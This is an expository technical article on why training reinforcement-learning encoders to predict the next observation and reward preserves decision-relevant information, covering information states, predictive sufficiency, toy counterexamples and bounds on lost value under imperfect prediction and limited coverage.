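# Training encoders to predict the next observation: the information-theoretic case and its evidence

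## Background: encoders, prediction and decisions

In reinforcement learning, an encoder is a function that compresses what an agent has seen and done so far into a summary, usually a list of numbers, which the agent uses to choose its next action. One common way to train an encoder is to adjust it until a model given only the summary and the chosen action can predict what the agent will observe next. The idea is that a summary good enough for predicting should also be good enough for choosing actions. Researchers can use information theory, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to state precisely both this idea and the conditions under which it holds.

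### Agents, histories and hidden states

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions. Everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. The agent's history, written h, is everything it has observed and done so far. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends the history at each step. If the agent takes action a after history h and then observes o′, its new history is h′ = (h, a, o′), where the prime marks the next time step.

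In the simplest environments, the current observation shows everything that matters, as it nearly does in a board game with all the pieces in view. Such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), some of the state is hidden. The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many places in the maze, and each place might call for a different action. The agent might be able to tell which place it is in by remembering the turns it took to get there.

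The classical answer to what an agent in a POMDP should remember is the belief state, the probability of each possible hidden state given the history. An agent that knows the belief state can act as well as one that remembers the whole history. But calculating it exactly requires a correct model of the environment, and even then it is intractable in all but small problems. A learned encoder is largely a substitute for this calculation.

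According to *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), research on learning in POMDPs implicitly treats the reward as part of the observation. Ni and colleagues instead assume that the agent cannot see rewards while it acts. If the observation includes the reward, an encoder that supports good forecasts of the next observation must also support good forecasts of the reward. If the observation excludes the reward, the designer has to add reward prediction as a separate requirement.

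### Why reward alone often trains an encoder poorly

An agent's history gets longer with every step, and most of what it contains is useless. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car in a busy city. The car's sensors pick up the traffic lights and the positions and speeds of other vehicles, which matter for driving, along with the colour of the buildings and the type of roadside trees, which don't. An encoder maps the history to a representation, written z, that ideally keeps the traffic lights and drops the trees. Too much information in z slows learning, while too little prevents the agent from learning the best policy. Many encoders also allow a recursive update, in which the agent computes the next z from the current z, the action and the new observation, without going back to the full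 history.

The most direct way to train an encoder is end to end, using only reward. The encoder and the policy form one network, and the algorithm updates both to increase reward. This has worked well in some settings, but Echchahed and Castro report that such methods become less data-efficient as environments grow more complex, and generalise worse, even to minor changes. When reward is sparse, the encoder gets little feedback, and its representation tends to capture only what predicts the return, according to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

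*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article on fine-tuning language models, roughly estimates how little information the reward provides in policy-gradient training. Policy-gradient methods run an episode, score it and make the actions in better-than-expected episodes more likely. With a single score at the end, an episode yields about one bit about what the task rewards. In one of the article's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so training could absorb about 320,000 bits in all. Supervised learning on text provides roughly one bit per token, and an episode can run to thousands of tokens. If the starting policy never earns any reward, the reward carries no bits and the agent learns nothing. The article limits the estimate to policy gradients and mentions that agents trained to predict their observations might extract more per episode.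 That is plausible, but a bit about the observation is less useful than a bit about the reward if it describes irrelevant details such as roadside trees.

Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) show the difficulty in a controlled setting in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. They gave each agent a ready-made belief state, a cloud of weighted guesses about the hidden state, and varied only the encoder that compressed the cloud and how they trained it. In the Beacon Sweep task, the agent has to reach five survivors whose positions it knows only through such a cloud. A Set Transformer, which uses attention to compare the guesses with one another, did poorly when it learned from reward alone. The same network with the same settings came close to perfect success after pretraining to reconstruct the cloud. In another task, Odd–Even, the agent has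 to name a hidden whole number between 1 and 50 from noisy readings that are always odd if the number is odd and even if it is even. The Set Transformer succeeded 22% of the time when trained from reward, 62% after reconstruction pretraining, and 87% after pretraining to output the probability of each candidate number.

The network clearly had the capacity for the right representation but did not learn it from reward alone. Pretraining does not always help, however. On two tasks in which a simulated robot hunts for a moving target, it mostly failed to beat end-to-end training and sometimes did worse. Gupta and colleagues also pretrained their encoders to reconstruct the belief or to output labels chosen for the task, not to predict the next observation.

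*Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that play video games and discard each experience after one update, which makes the information in reward especially scarce. The researchers added latent prediction, in which the encoder learns to predict its own representation of the next observation rather than the observation itself. One of their three base algorithms learned faster in every game tested, and another did so in most of the Atari games. The third was incompatible with the added objective until they changed how it combined the two sets of updates. Results like these suggest that prediction is useful, but they don't explain why it should make an encoder keep the right information. Echchahed and Castro list the lack of theoretical guarantees among the drawbacks of such auxiliary tasks.

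### Measuring information in bits

The argument for prediction rests on five quantities, and a coin is enough to illustrate all of them.

Log loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gave to the observed outcome. If a model gives heads a probability of one half and the coin lands heads, the log loss is 1 bit. Minimising log loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the next observation. Language models learn this way, one token at a time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that the losses on a text's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the whole text's probability. This sum is also the length of the corresponding lossless encoding, so a model that predicts the text better also encodes it in fewer bits.

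Entropy, H(X), is the average log loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. It equals the sum of p log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the extra log loss a model incurs on average when its probabilities are wrong. If outcomes follow probabilities p and the model uses q, it is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over the outcomes. For example, a model that predicts heads with probability 3/4 for a fair coin has an average log loss about 0.21 bits per toss above the minimum. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) presents the same number as the rate at which evidence builds up against a false hypothesis. After 100 tosses of the fair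 coin, the typical record favours the fair-coin hypothesis over the 3/4 hypothesis by a factor of more than a million.

An agent's excess log loss is the amount by which its model's log loss exceeds that of the best predictor with access to the full history. Suwandi (2026) shows in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that, over a whole interaction, this excess equals a KL divergence between two distributions of experience, one produced by the ideal predictor and the other by the learned model. Both distributions assume that actions are chosen by a fixed behaviour policy, the same rule that chose them when researchers collected the training data. A model with no excess log loss must therefore agree with the ideal predictor wherever the data go, but it may predict anything in situations the data never reach. Coverage, meaning how well the data include the situations and actions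 the agent will meet when it acts, is therefore a separate requirement from low loss.

Mutual information, I(X; Y), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, or H(X) − H(X | Y). If someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result on a slip of paper, the slip carries 1 bit of information about the toss, while a second, independent toss carries none.

Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is how much information Y gives about X once Z is known. Suppose someone copies the result of one fair coin toss onto two slips. Each slip carries 1 bit about the other, but for a person who saw the coin land, neither slip adds anything about the other, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Two separate tosses carry no information about each other, but once someone announces whether they matched, each toss determines the other. Conditional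 mutual information is never negative, and *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) gives its upper bound, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known.

### Three standards for a representation

An agent cares about more than its next reward. Its return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones; at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. The value of a policy is the return one can expect from following it. The optimal action-value function, written Q*(h, a), is the expected return from taking action a after history h and then acting as well as possible. It satisfies a recursive equation, in which r is the immediate reward:

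Q*(h, a) = E[r | h, a] + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(h′, a′)]

The best policy simply takes the action with the highest Q*.

At minimum, z must be able to express the best policy. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) formalize this requirement for fully observed states in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* The encoder may give two states the same representation only if the best policy behaves the same way in both. A stricter requirement is that z can express Q*. The encoder may then merge two states only if each action has the same Q* value in both. Ni and colleagues apply this stricter condition to histories.

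A representation can express the best policy without being able to express Q*. Suppose a maze's left door hides a prize of 10 or 2, depending on something the agent saw earlier, while the right door always hides 1. Left is the best choice either way, so a representation that forgets the earlier clue can still express the best policy, but it can't express Q*. This loss can matter in practice. Citing an earlier theorem, Rakelly and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can fail to find the best policy even when the representation it uses can express that policy. If z can express Q*, the standard Q-learning algorithm does converge to the best policy, though possibly not in any reasonable time.

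Predictive sufficiency is defined without reference to reward. It requires that z and the action predict the next observation as well as the full history and the action do. Suppose the agent in the maze has learned that the next room has green wallpaper. A representation that expresses Q* can drop this fact, but a predictively sufficient one has to keep it. The wallpaper is a distractor, a part of the observation that is irrelevant to the task.

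### The claim

The claim is that training z to predict the next observation makes z keep the decision-relevant information, meaning the part of the history that changes which action is best or how much an action is worth. The best forecast from z and the action has an average log loss of H(o′ | z, a), and the best forecast from the whole history and the action has H(o′ | h, a). Because z comes from h, the first loss is at least as large as the second. The gap between them is I(o′; h | z, a), the number of bits the history still provides about the next observation once z and the action are known. Predictive sufficiency means that this gap is zero, which under the claim is enough to ensure that z retains the decision-relevant information.

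An encoder trained only to predict the next observation may discard information that later decisions need. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026), which studies summaries that a language model writes in plain text, distinguishes a state sufficient for the next observation from a full belief state, which is sufficient for all future ones. For example, an agent that reads a door code ten steps before it reaches the door could forget the code immediately and still predict the next corridor just as well. A state sufficient for the next observation is also a full belief state if the model accurately predicts how one state turns into the next. The encoder may also discard information about reward. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, states that predictive sufficiency does not imply sufficiency for control, whereas Ni and colleagues prove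 that observation-predictive encoders can express Q*. These statements are compatible because Ni and colleagues include reward prediction and a recursive update in their definition of such an encoder, and Kim makes an exception for representations that preserve reward and the distinctions that matter for action. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much must be added to next-observation prediction to make it sufficient for control, and how often ordinary training provides those additions without being designed to.

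The argument comes in three forms. The likelihood form works directly with log loss, as above. The information-bottleneck form penalizes every bit that z keeps about the past and rewards the bits that are informative about the future. The contrastive form trains a model to pick the true next observation out of a set of decoys instead of forecasting it; InfoNCE is the best-known loss of this type.

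### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof holds for every environment that meets its assumptions. Those assumptions tend to include a perfect predictor and data covering every situation. No trained agent has either, so bounds for imperfect predictors and guarantees for limited data matter as much as the exact result. A counterexample in one tiny environment is enough to refute a general claim, but it doesn't show whether real tasks resemble that environment.

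Experiments measure what training tends to produce, and their results are easy to overinterpret. Kim describes the common mistake of treating a good score on video prediction, or on a probe (a small model trained to read some fact off the representation), as evidence that an agent could plan with the representation. A fairer test is to freeze the encoder, train a policy on top of z and measure how well the agent acts. Success shows that z kept enough information for that task, but failure is harder to interpret because the information may be present in a form that the learning algorithm could not use. Gupta and colleagues' Set Transformer failed or succeeded at the same task depending on how its training began, so failure should not be blamed too quickly on the network's capacity. Benchmark scores for agents that learn prediction and reward together are even harder to interpret, because a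 gain could come from better information in z or merely from smoother optimisation.

Kim points out that a model trained only on recorded data can learn which events occur together without learning what would have happened under a different action. If the behaviour policy always braked at red lights, the recordings don't show what happens when the car doesn't brake.

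## Proofs for exact prediction

A trained model can forecast the next observation worse than the best predictor with the full history for two reasons. The encoder may have dropped information relevant to the forecast, or the part of the model that turns the encoder's output z into probabilities may use z badly. An identity splits the excess log loss into one term for each cause. Much of the theoretical case for predicting the next observation starts from this identity, which also makes it fairly easy to see what such training can miss.

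### Splitting the excess log loss

The derivation compares three forecasts of the next observation. The ideal forecast, p(o′ | h, a), is the true probability of the next observation given the full history and the action. The best forecast from z, p(o′ | z, a), is the average of the ideal forecasts over the histories that the encoder maps to the same z, weighted by how often each occurs with that action in the data. The model's forecast is q(o′ | z, a).

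When o′ occurs, the model's log loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by log₂ [p(o′ | h, a) / q(o′ | z, a)]. Multiplying and dividing by the best forecast from z turns this into a sum:

log₂ [p(o′ | h, a) / q(o′ | z, a)] = log₂ [p(o′ | h, a) / p(o′ | z, a)] + log₂ [p(o′ | z, a) / q(o′ | z, a)]

Now average both terms over the data. The average of the first term is the conditional mutual information I(o′; h | z, a), because it measures how much better one can forecast with h than with z alone. In the second term, the history appears only through z. Among all the cases that share a given z and a, the observation o′ turns up with frequency p(o′ | z, a), so this average is a KL divergence between the best forecast from z and the model's. Hence:

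excess log loss = I(o′; h | z, a) + average KL( p(o′ | z, a) ‖ q(o′ | z, a) )

Suwandi proves the identity for a whole interaction, where both terms are sums over the steps. The KL term is zero if the model outputs the best forecast from z, so the smallest excess loss for a given encoder is the conditional mutual information. In Suwandi's example, the first observation is a fair bit and the second repeats it. An encoder that drops the first observation has an excess loss of 1 bit, which further training can't remove while the encoder stays fixed.

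*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) shows that the version without actions applies to language models, using a decomposition credited to Silva and co-authors. Suppose a model meets two contexts equally often. After one of them, the next token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and after the other, the probabilities are reversed. If the encoder maps both contexts to the same z, the best forecast from z is 50–50, and the average excess loss is 0.53 bits. If the output layer then gives A a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the loss rises by another 0.03 bits. Better training of the output layer can remove the 0.03 bits but not the 0.53 bits caused by the encoder.

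Neither term of the identity can be negative, so the excess log loss is zero only if both terms are zero. The mutual information is zero exactly when p(o′ | z, a) equals p(o′ | h, a) for every history and action that occur in the data. This condition is predictive sufficiency restricted to those histories and actions.

The argument also works with losses other than log loss. In *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, Wang and Dai (2026) prove that, for every strictly proper loss, the best achievable loss from a summary equals the best achievable loss from the full data exactly when the summary is predictively sufficient. A strictly proper loss is one that a forecaster can minimise on average only by reporting the true probabilities. They also prove that the predictive distribution is a sufficient summary, and that one can compute it from any other sufficient summary.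 With actions, a predictively sufficient encoder may therefore merge two histories only if they lead to the same forecast for every action.

Even so, such an encoder can often discard most of the history. Chedid gives the example of two biased coins, one of which lands on A 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly. The best forecast of the next toss depends only on the number of As so far minus the number of Bs. After AAB the difference is 1, which makes the first coin four times as likely as the second, so the next toss is A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. ABA and BAA give the same forecast. An encoder can therefore replace a sequence of any length with this difference.

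### Payoffs that depend on the next observation

Suppose the agent's payoff, u(a, o′), depends only on its action and the next observation. Its expected payoff for taking action a after history h is the sum of p(o′ | h, a) × u(a, o′) over the possible next observations. If z is predictively sufficient, p(o′ | z, a) equals p(o′ | h, a), so each action has the same expected payoff whether the agent calculates it from z or from h. The agent can therefore choose as well from z as from the whole history.

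The proof works for any payoff of this form, including ones that nobody had in mind when training the encoder. But it requires the two forecasts to agree for every action the agent might consider. Zero excess loss guarantees this only if the behaviour policy sometimes took each of those actions in each situation.

The converse also holds if the agent may have to accept or refuse any bet on the next observation. Suppose the encoder merges two histories, and the next room has a green door with probability 0.7 after one and 0.4 after the other. The agent can buy a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 if the door is green. Buying it gains 0.15 on average after the first history and loses 0.15 after the second, so an agent that can't tell the histories apart has to make the wrong choice after one of them. An agent with a single fixed task can often manage with a coarser representation, as Wang and Dai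 acknowledge.

In reinforcement learning, however, the reward need not depend on the next observation, and an action can have consequences many steps later. A small example of each problem shows how an encoder can predict the next observation perfectly and still be useless for the task.

### Two examples of what one-step prediction leaves out

In the first example, the agent sees a fresh fair coin toss at every step and earns 1 for naming the side it sees, or 0 for naming the wrong one. Each toss is independent of the earlier ones, so the history doesn't help predict the next toss. An encoder that maps every history to the same constant therefore has zero excess log loss. But an agent that sees only this constant has to guess, and earns 1/2 per step on average instead of 1. The theorem about payoffs doesn't apply, because the reward depends on the current toss and not on the next one.

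Making the reward part of what the model predicts fixes this. Suppose the behaviour policy named heads or tails at random. The history and the action determine the reward, but the constant z and the action alone leave it as uncertain as a fair coin toss, so the same encoder now has an excess loss of 1 bit.

That figure depends on the behaviour policy, because predicting the reward reveals the missing information only if the data contain mistakes. If the data came from an expert that always named the coin correctly, the reward is always 1, the constant encoder predicts it perfectly, and the excess loss is zero. With an expert that is right 90% of the time, the excess loss is 0.47 bits.

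The second example has a delayed reward. At step 1 a light shows red or green with equal probability. At step 2 the agent sees a blank wall, and at step 3 it faces a red door and a green door. Its only reward is 1 for opening the door that matches the light. The observation at step 2 and the reward for step 1 are the same whatever the light showed, so an encoder trained on the first step alone can drop the colour and still have zero excess loss, even if it must also predict the reward. If the agent builds each z from the previous one, it no longer has the colour when it reaches the doors, and its average reward is 1/2.

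Training on all three steps closes this gap for encoders that use a recursive update. The third z can only contain the colour if the first two did, so dropping the colour at step 1 adds 1 bit of excess loss at step 3, assuming the behaviour policy chose doors at random. But an encoder that rereads the whole history at every step, as a transformer does, can output a blank z at steps 1 and 2, look up the colour at step 3, and have zero excess loss throughout.

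In this task, that agent still opens the right door. But suppose it has to choose a door by pressing a button at step 1, with the reward still arriving at step 3. At step 3 the encoder can read both the colour and the button from the history, so it predicts the reward perfectly. At step 1, however, z is blank, so the agent presses a button at random. The encoder has zero excess loss on every observation and reward, yet the agent earns half of what it could. Requiring a recursive update rules out this encoder.

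Ni and colleagues prove that the problem is specific to partial observability. In an MDP, an encoder that is sufficient for predicting the next state is also sufficient for predicting the state any number of steps ahead, because the next state contains everything relevant to the states after it. They credit Castro and co-authors with a 2009 counterexample showing that this fails in POMDPs.

Requiring z to predict more than the next observation can also avoid the problem. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) defines predictive sufficiency over the entire future, so z must forecast all later observations as well as the history does. Requiring good next-step forecasts and a recursive update achieves the same thing. The model forecasts o′ from z and an action. For each possible o′, the update gives the next z, from which the model forecasts the following observation, and so on.

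Wang and Dai find that the smallest state sufficient for predicting a fixed number of future steps may not support a recursive update, because the window of steps it covers moves forward as time passes. The smallest state sufficient for predicting the whole future always supports one, because it contains the joint probabilities of the next observation and everything after it. Once the next observation arrives, conditioning on it gives the new forecast.

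### Information states

The two examples suggest that z should predict the reward, predict the next observation and support a recursive update. In control theory, an information state is a summary of the history that is good enough for choosing actions. *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) gives two definitions of an information state.

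Under the first definition, z is an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and action:

- **Reward:** E[r | h, a] = E[r | z, a]. The summary gives the same expected reward as the history.
- **Latent prediction:** P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a). The summary forecasts its own next value as well as the history does.

The second definition keeps the reward condition but replaces latent prediction with two conditions that are often easier to check. One is the recursive update, z′ = f(z, a, o′) for some function f. The other is predictive sufficiency for the next observation, P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | z, a).

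The second definition implies the first. The probability of a particular next summary, given h and a, is the total probability of the observations o′ that lead to it. Because of the recursive update, z and a alone determine which observations these are. Because of predictive sufficiency, z and a also determine their probabilities. So the total depends on the history only through z.

Subramanian and colleagues also prove that an information state is enough to act optimally. Take a task with a final step T and work backwards. At step T there is no future, so Q*(h, a) is simply the expected reward, which by the reward condition one can compute from z. Now suppose that at step t + 1 the value of the best continuation depends on the history only through z′, and call it V(z′). Then at step t:

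Q*(h, a) = E[r | h, a] + γ E[V(z′) | h, a] = E[r | z, a] + γ E[V(z′) | z, a]

The reward condition justifies replacing h with z in the first expectation, and latent prediction justifies it in the second. So Q* at step t also depends on the history only through z, and repeating the argument proves this for every step back to step 1. The theorem extends to tasks without a final step if later rewards are discounted. The proof uses only expected rewards, so z doesn't have to predict how rewards vary around their average.

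The second definition is stricter than the first, as an example in Subramanian and colleagues' paper shows, although their abstract describes the two as equivalent. In the example, an MDP's state has two parts that evolve separately, and only the first affects the reward. The first part alone predicts the reward and its own next value, so it meets the first definition. It doesn't meet the second, because the next observation includes the second part, which it can't predict. The paper compares this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which a screen of random noise occupies an agent that tries to predict everything it sees. The green wallpaper in the maze is a milder case of this problem.

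Some information states are much simpler than the belief state. If an agent sees the true state of an MDP only after a fixed delay, the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since then form an information state. If a machine slowly wears out and the agent sees its condition only when it stops the machine for inspection, the condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then form an information state. The agent can track these two numbers without knowing how fast the machine wears out, which it would need to know to calculate the belief.

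Whether the history includes past rewards also matters. Ni and colleagues leave them out, but *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) includes past costs, because rewards can carry information about the hidden state. If a maze gives a bonus in only one wing, an agent that receives it knows which wing it is in. An encoder that isn't given past rewards can't use such clues, however well it predicts.

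### The chain from observations to actions

Ni and colleagues arrange these conditions in a chain, from the most demanding to the least:

1. z predicts the reward and the next observation, and supports a recursive update.
2. z predicts the reward and its own next value.
3. z can express Q*.
4. z can express the best policy.

Each condition implies the one below it. The two proofs above show that 1 implies 2 and that 2 implies 3. Condition 3 implies 4 because the best policy picks the action with the highest Q*.

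None of the converse implications holds. Condition 2 doesn't imply condition 1, as the irrelevant half of the state in the MDP example shows. Condition 4 doesn't imply condition 3, as the earlier maze with a prize of 10 or 2 behind its left door showed. A two-step task without discounting, in which the agent's actions make no difference, shows that condition 3 doesn't imply condition 2. After one clue the agent receives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, and after another it receives nothing immediately and 1 later. Q* is 1 for every action after both clues, so an encoder that only has to express Q* can merge them. But then z can't predict the immediate reward. It can't predict the next z either, because the two cases have different values at the second step and the encoder has to separate them there.

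Latent prediction guarantees almost nothing without the reward condition, because an encoder that maps every history to the same constant predicts its own next output perfectly. This is the simplest case of collapse. The reward condition excludes the constant encoder unless each action has the same expected reward after every history, in which case the agent can choose just as well without knowing the history. Observation prediction needs this protection less, because the encoder can't change the observations to make them easier to predict. But it still permits a constant encoder when the observations are unpredictable, as in the coin example.

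Ni and colleagues also prove that an encoder doesn't always need a separate reward model. If z can express Q* and predicts its own next value, the expected reward follows by subtraction:

E[r | h, a] = Q*(z, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(z′, a′) | z, a]

So an agent that learns Q* end to end, with latent prediction as its only auxiliary task, aims at the same representation as an agent that first learns a reward model and a latent model and then a policy. They designed a simple algorithm based on this result and tested it on several benchmarks. The proof assumes that the agent has already learned Q* exactly, which isn't true early in training. If rewards are rare, it may take a long time before learning Q* constrains the encoder much.

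They also show that if a model can reconstruct the current observation from z, and z predicts its own next value, then z also predicts the next observation. In an MDP, reconstruction alone meets every condition in the chain, because the observation is the state and z keeps all of it. Reconstruction alone is not enough in a POMDP, because an encoder could preserve the current observation perfectly and keep nothing else.

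Ni and colleagues' claim that latent prediction by itself implies a recursive update is wrong as stated. Suppose an agent sees two independent fair bits, one after the other, and earns 1 for saying correctly whether they match. An encoder that rereads the whole history could output a blank z after the first bit, and "match" or "differ" after the second. Whatever the first bit was, the next z is "match" with probability 1/2, so the blank z predicts the next z as well as the history does. The reward condition also holds, so this encoder meets the first definition of an information state. But the blank z and the second bit don't determine whether the bits match, so an agent that updates z step by step could only guess.

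The mistake doesn't affect the chain, because condition 1 assumes the recursive update. But it means a designer who wants an agent with a compact running memory has to require the recursive update separately, even if z predicts both the reward and its own next value. Ni and colleagues note that recurrent networks meet this requirement by construction and transformers don't.

### Belief states, predictive state representations and causal states

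The idea that a summary of the past can replace the past is much older than deep learning. Subramanian and colleagues trace the use of belief states in POMDPs to work by Åström in 1965. A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state. It satisfies the second definition of an information state because these probabilities determine the expected reward and the probability of each observation, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the old one, the action and the new observation. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the classical guarantee for belief states as a special case of a more general result about recursively updated summaries. In the two-coin example, let s be the number of As minus the number of Bs. Then s is a compressed belief state, since the probability that the coin is the one that favours A is 4ˢ / (1 + 4ˢ).

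According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), Striebel introduced the "sufficient statistic for optimal control" in 1965, and the term "predictive sufficiency" goes back to the statisticians Bernardo and Smith. The paper lists several methods from 2018 to 2020 that train a recurrent encoder to predict the reward and the next observation. This training aims at an information state, whether or not the methods' designers described it that way.

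A belief state requires a list of possible hidden states, which a learning agent usually doesn't have. Predictive state representations, which Littman and co-authors proposed around 2002, don't need one. They summarise the history by the probabilities of future observations under various sequences of actions, so the summary refers only to things the agent can observe. Subramanian and colleagues point out that such a summary predicts observations but not necessarily rewards, as the coin-naming example shows. They also note that a predictive state representation has to give the same predictions as the history for entire futures, while an information state only has to do so one step ahead, which is simpler to check and to turn into a training loss.

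Causal states come from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how much memory a process needs to generate its own behaviour. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for the whole future. Crutchfield and Young developed the idea in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield extended it in 2001. The definition covers processes that run without intervention, so it involves neither actions nor rewards, and it emphasises finding the smallest possible representation. Wang and Dai's full-future state belongs to the same tradition, and they cite causal-state theory for its recursive structure.

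### Bellman sufficiency

*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) gives a definition for agents that have to learn which environment they are in. It calls a state Bellman-sufficient if the state determines which actions are available, the probabilities of the next observation, the loss (which plays the role of the reward) and the next state. The last three correspond to the second definition of an information state. The requirement about available actions matters if the history affects what the agent is allowed to do, for instance if it can only open a door after picking up the key.

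The conditions must hold in each possible environment separately, as if the environment were known. In the two-coin example, a blank state is therefore Bellman-sufficient for forecasting the tosses, because earlier tosses don't help forecast the next one once the coin is known. But an agent that doesn't know which coin it has needs the count. Xu separately requires the state to preserve the information in the history about the unknown environment, or about whichever aspect of it the agent needs to learn.

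Excess log loss, as Suwandi defines it, accounts for this uncertainty because its ideal predictor isn't given the environment either, and averages over the possible ones according to the evidence in the history. An encoder trained on tosses from both coins has to keep the count to reach zero excess loss. If it is trained on tosses from only one coin, a blank z reaches zero, so training doesn't push it to keep the evidence an agent would need to recognise the other coin.

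## Bounds for imperfect prediction

A trained encoder almost never reaches zero excess log loss, so the proofs for exact prediction don't directly cover real agents. A useful guarantee must limit the reward an agent can lose when its predictions are slightly wrong. Suwandi's guarantee starts from the average loss on the training data, while the one by Subramanian and colleagues starts from the largest error at any history. Under both, the agent loses little reward if the errors are small enough, but the errors often have to be much smaller than this suggests.

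### From excess log loss to lost reward

Let η be the model's excess log loss over a whole episode, in bits. η adds up over steps, so an excess of 0.0002 bits per step over 100 steps gives η = 0.02. It is also the KL divergence between the ideal predictor's and the model's distributions over episodes under the behaviour policy.

Pinsker's inequality turns this number into a limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

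total variation ≤ √((ln 2 / 2) × η)

For η = 0.02 the limit is 0.083. This means that as long as the behaviour policy chooses the actions, the model's probability for any event, such as the agent reaching the exit of a maze, is within 8.3 percentage points of the ideal predictor's.

If the total return of an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected return equals the average, over all thresholds x from 0 to 1, of the probability that the return exceeds x. The model's error in each of those probabilities is at most the total variation distance, so its error in the expected return is too. The model's estimate of the behaviour policy's value is therefore within 0.083 of the true value.

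But the agent won't keep following the behaviour policy. It uses the model to plan, which means choosing the policy with the highest predicted return, and that policy may often visit situations that are rare in the data. Suwandi measures this mismatch with a coverage coefficient. For a policy π, it is the largest value, over all steps, histories h and actions a, of this ratio:

P(π reaches h and takes a) / P(the behaviour policy reaches h and takes a)

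If the coefficient κ is 10, π is at most ten times as likely as the behaviour policy to reach any given history and take any given action there. The excess log loss under the behaviour policy, η, is the sum of the model's forecast errors at each history and action, weighted by the behaviour policy's probabilities. Switching to π multiplies each weight by at most κ, so the excess log loss under π is at most κη.

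What remains is to compare the best policy with the one the planner chose. The planner can go wrong because the model undervalues the best policy or because it overvalues the chosen one. If both policies have coefficients of at most κ, each of these errors is at most √((ln 2 / 2) × κη). With exact planning there is no other source of loss, because the chosen policy has the highest value according to the model. Adding the two errors gives the planning bound that Suwandi published in October 2026:

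loss of value ≤ √(2 ln 2 × κ × η)

With η = 0.02 bits, the bound is about 0.17 for a coefficient of 1 and 0.53 for a coefficient of 10. Once κη is above 0.72 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 with a coefficient of 10 would require the model's excess to be below 0.0002 bits for the whole episode.

The figure for a coefficient of 1 is a limiting case, because both policies can have that coefficient only if they act exactly as the behaviour policy did, and then they earn the same and the agent loses nothing. If the best policy and the chosen one are deterministic and behave differently, at least one of them must have a coefficient of 2 or more, because the behaviour policy has to divide its choices between their actions where they first differ. The bound for η = 0.02 is then at least 0.24.

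The bound also requires that the observation include the reward and that the behaviour policy depend only on the recorded history. A human driver who brakes on hearing a siren that the recording lacks breaks the second condition. If planning isn't exact, its shortfall adds to the loss. Finally, η can't be read off a training curve, because it is the predictor's loss minus the ideal predictor's loss, which is usually unknown, and it is measured on the full distribution of episodes instead of a finite sample.

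### What the planner may look at

The bound applies to encoders because any information about the next observation that z drops counts towards η. But a planner in Suwandi's setting can use the whole history, not just z. In the previous section's task, where the agent had to press a button at step 1 to choose a door, the encoder had zero excess loss, so the bound implies zero loss of value. Yet an agent that saw only z earned half the reward it could have.

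This does not contradict the theorem, because a planner with access to the history can read the colour of the light at step 1, use the model to forecast the reward for each button, and press the right one. The theorem also holds when policies can read only z, but it then compares the agent with the best such policy, which earns 1/2 in this task. If z supports a recursive update and each observation includes the reward, the planner needs only z.

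The benchmark is also limited because the ideal predictor averages over the possible environments, and so does the value in the bound. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely environments, one that gives a reward of 1 for the first action and one that gives a reward of 1 for the second. A tiny forecast error is enough to switch the planner from one action to the other. The average value stays the same, but the reward in one of the environments drops from 1 to 0.

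### Coverage

Zero excess loss guarantees very little if the data lack an action. In Suwandi's simplest counterexample, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and a second action gives it with probability 9/10. The behaviour policy always takes the safe action, so a model can predict that action's outcomes perfectly, wrongly give the second action a 1/10 chance of reward, and still have zero excess loss. The planner then picks the safe action, and its expected reward is 2/5 below the best possible. The chosen policy has a coefficient of 1 because it matches the behaviour policy, but the best policy's coefficient is infinite. Accurate forecasts of what the agent does are therefore not enough to show that it does well.

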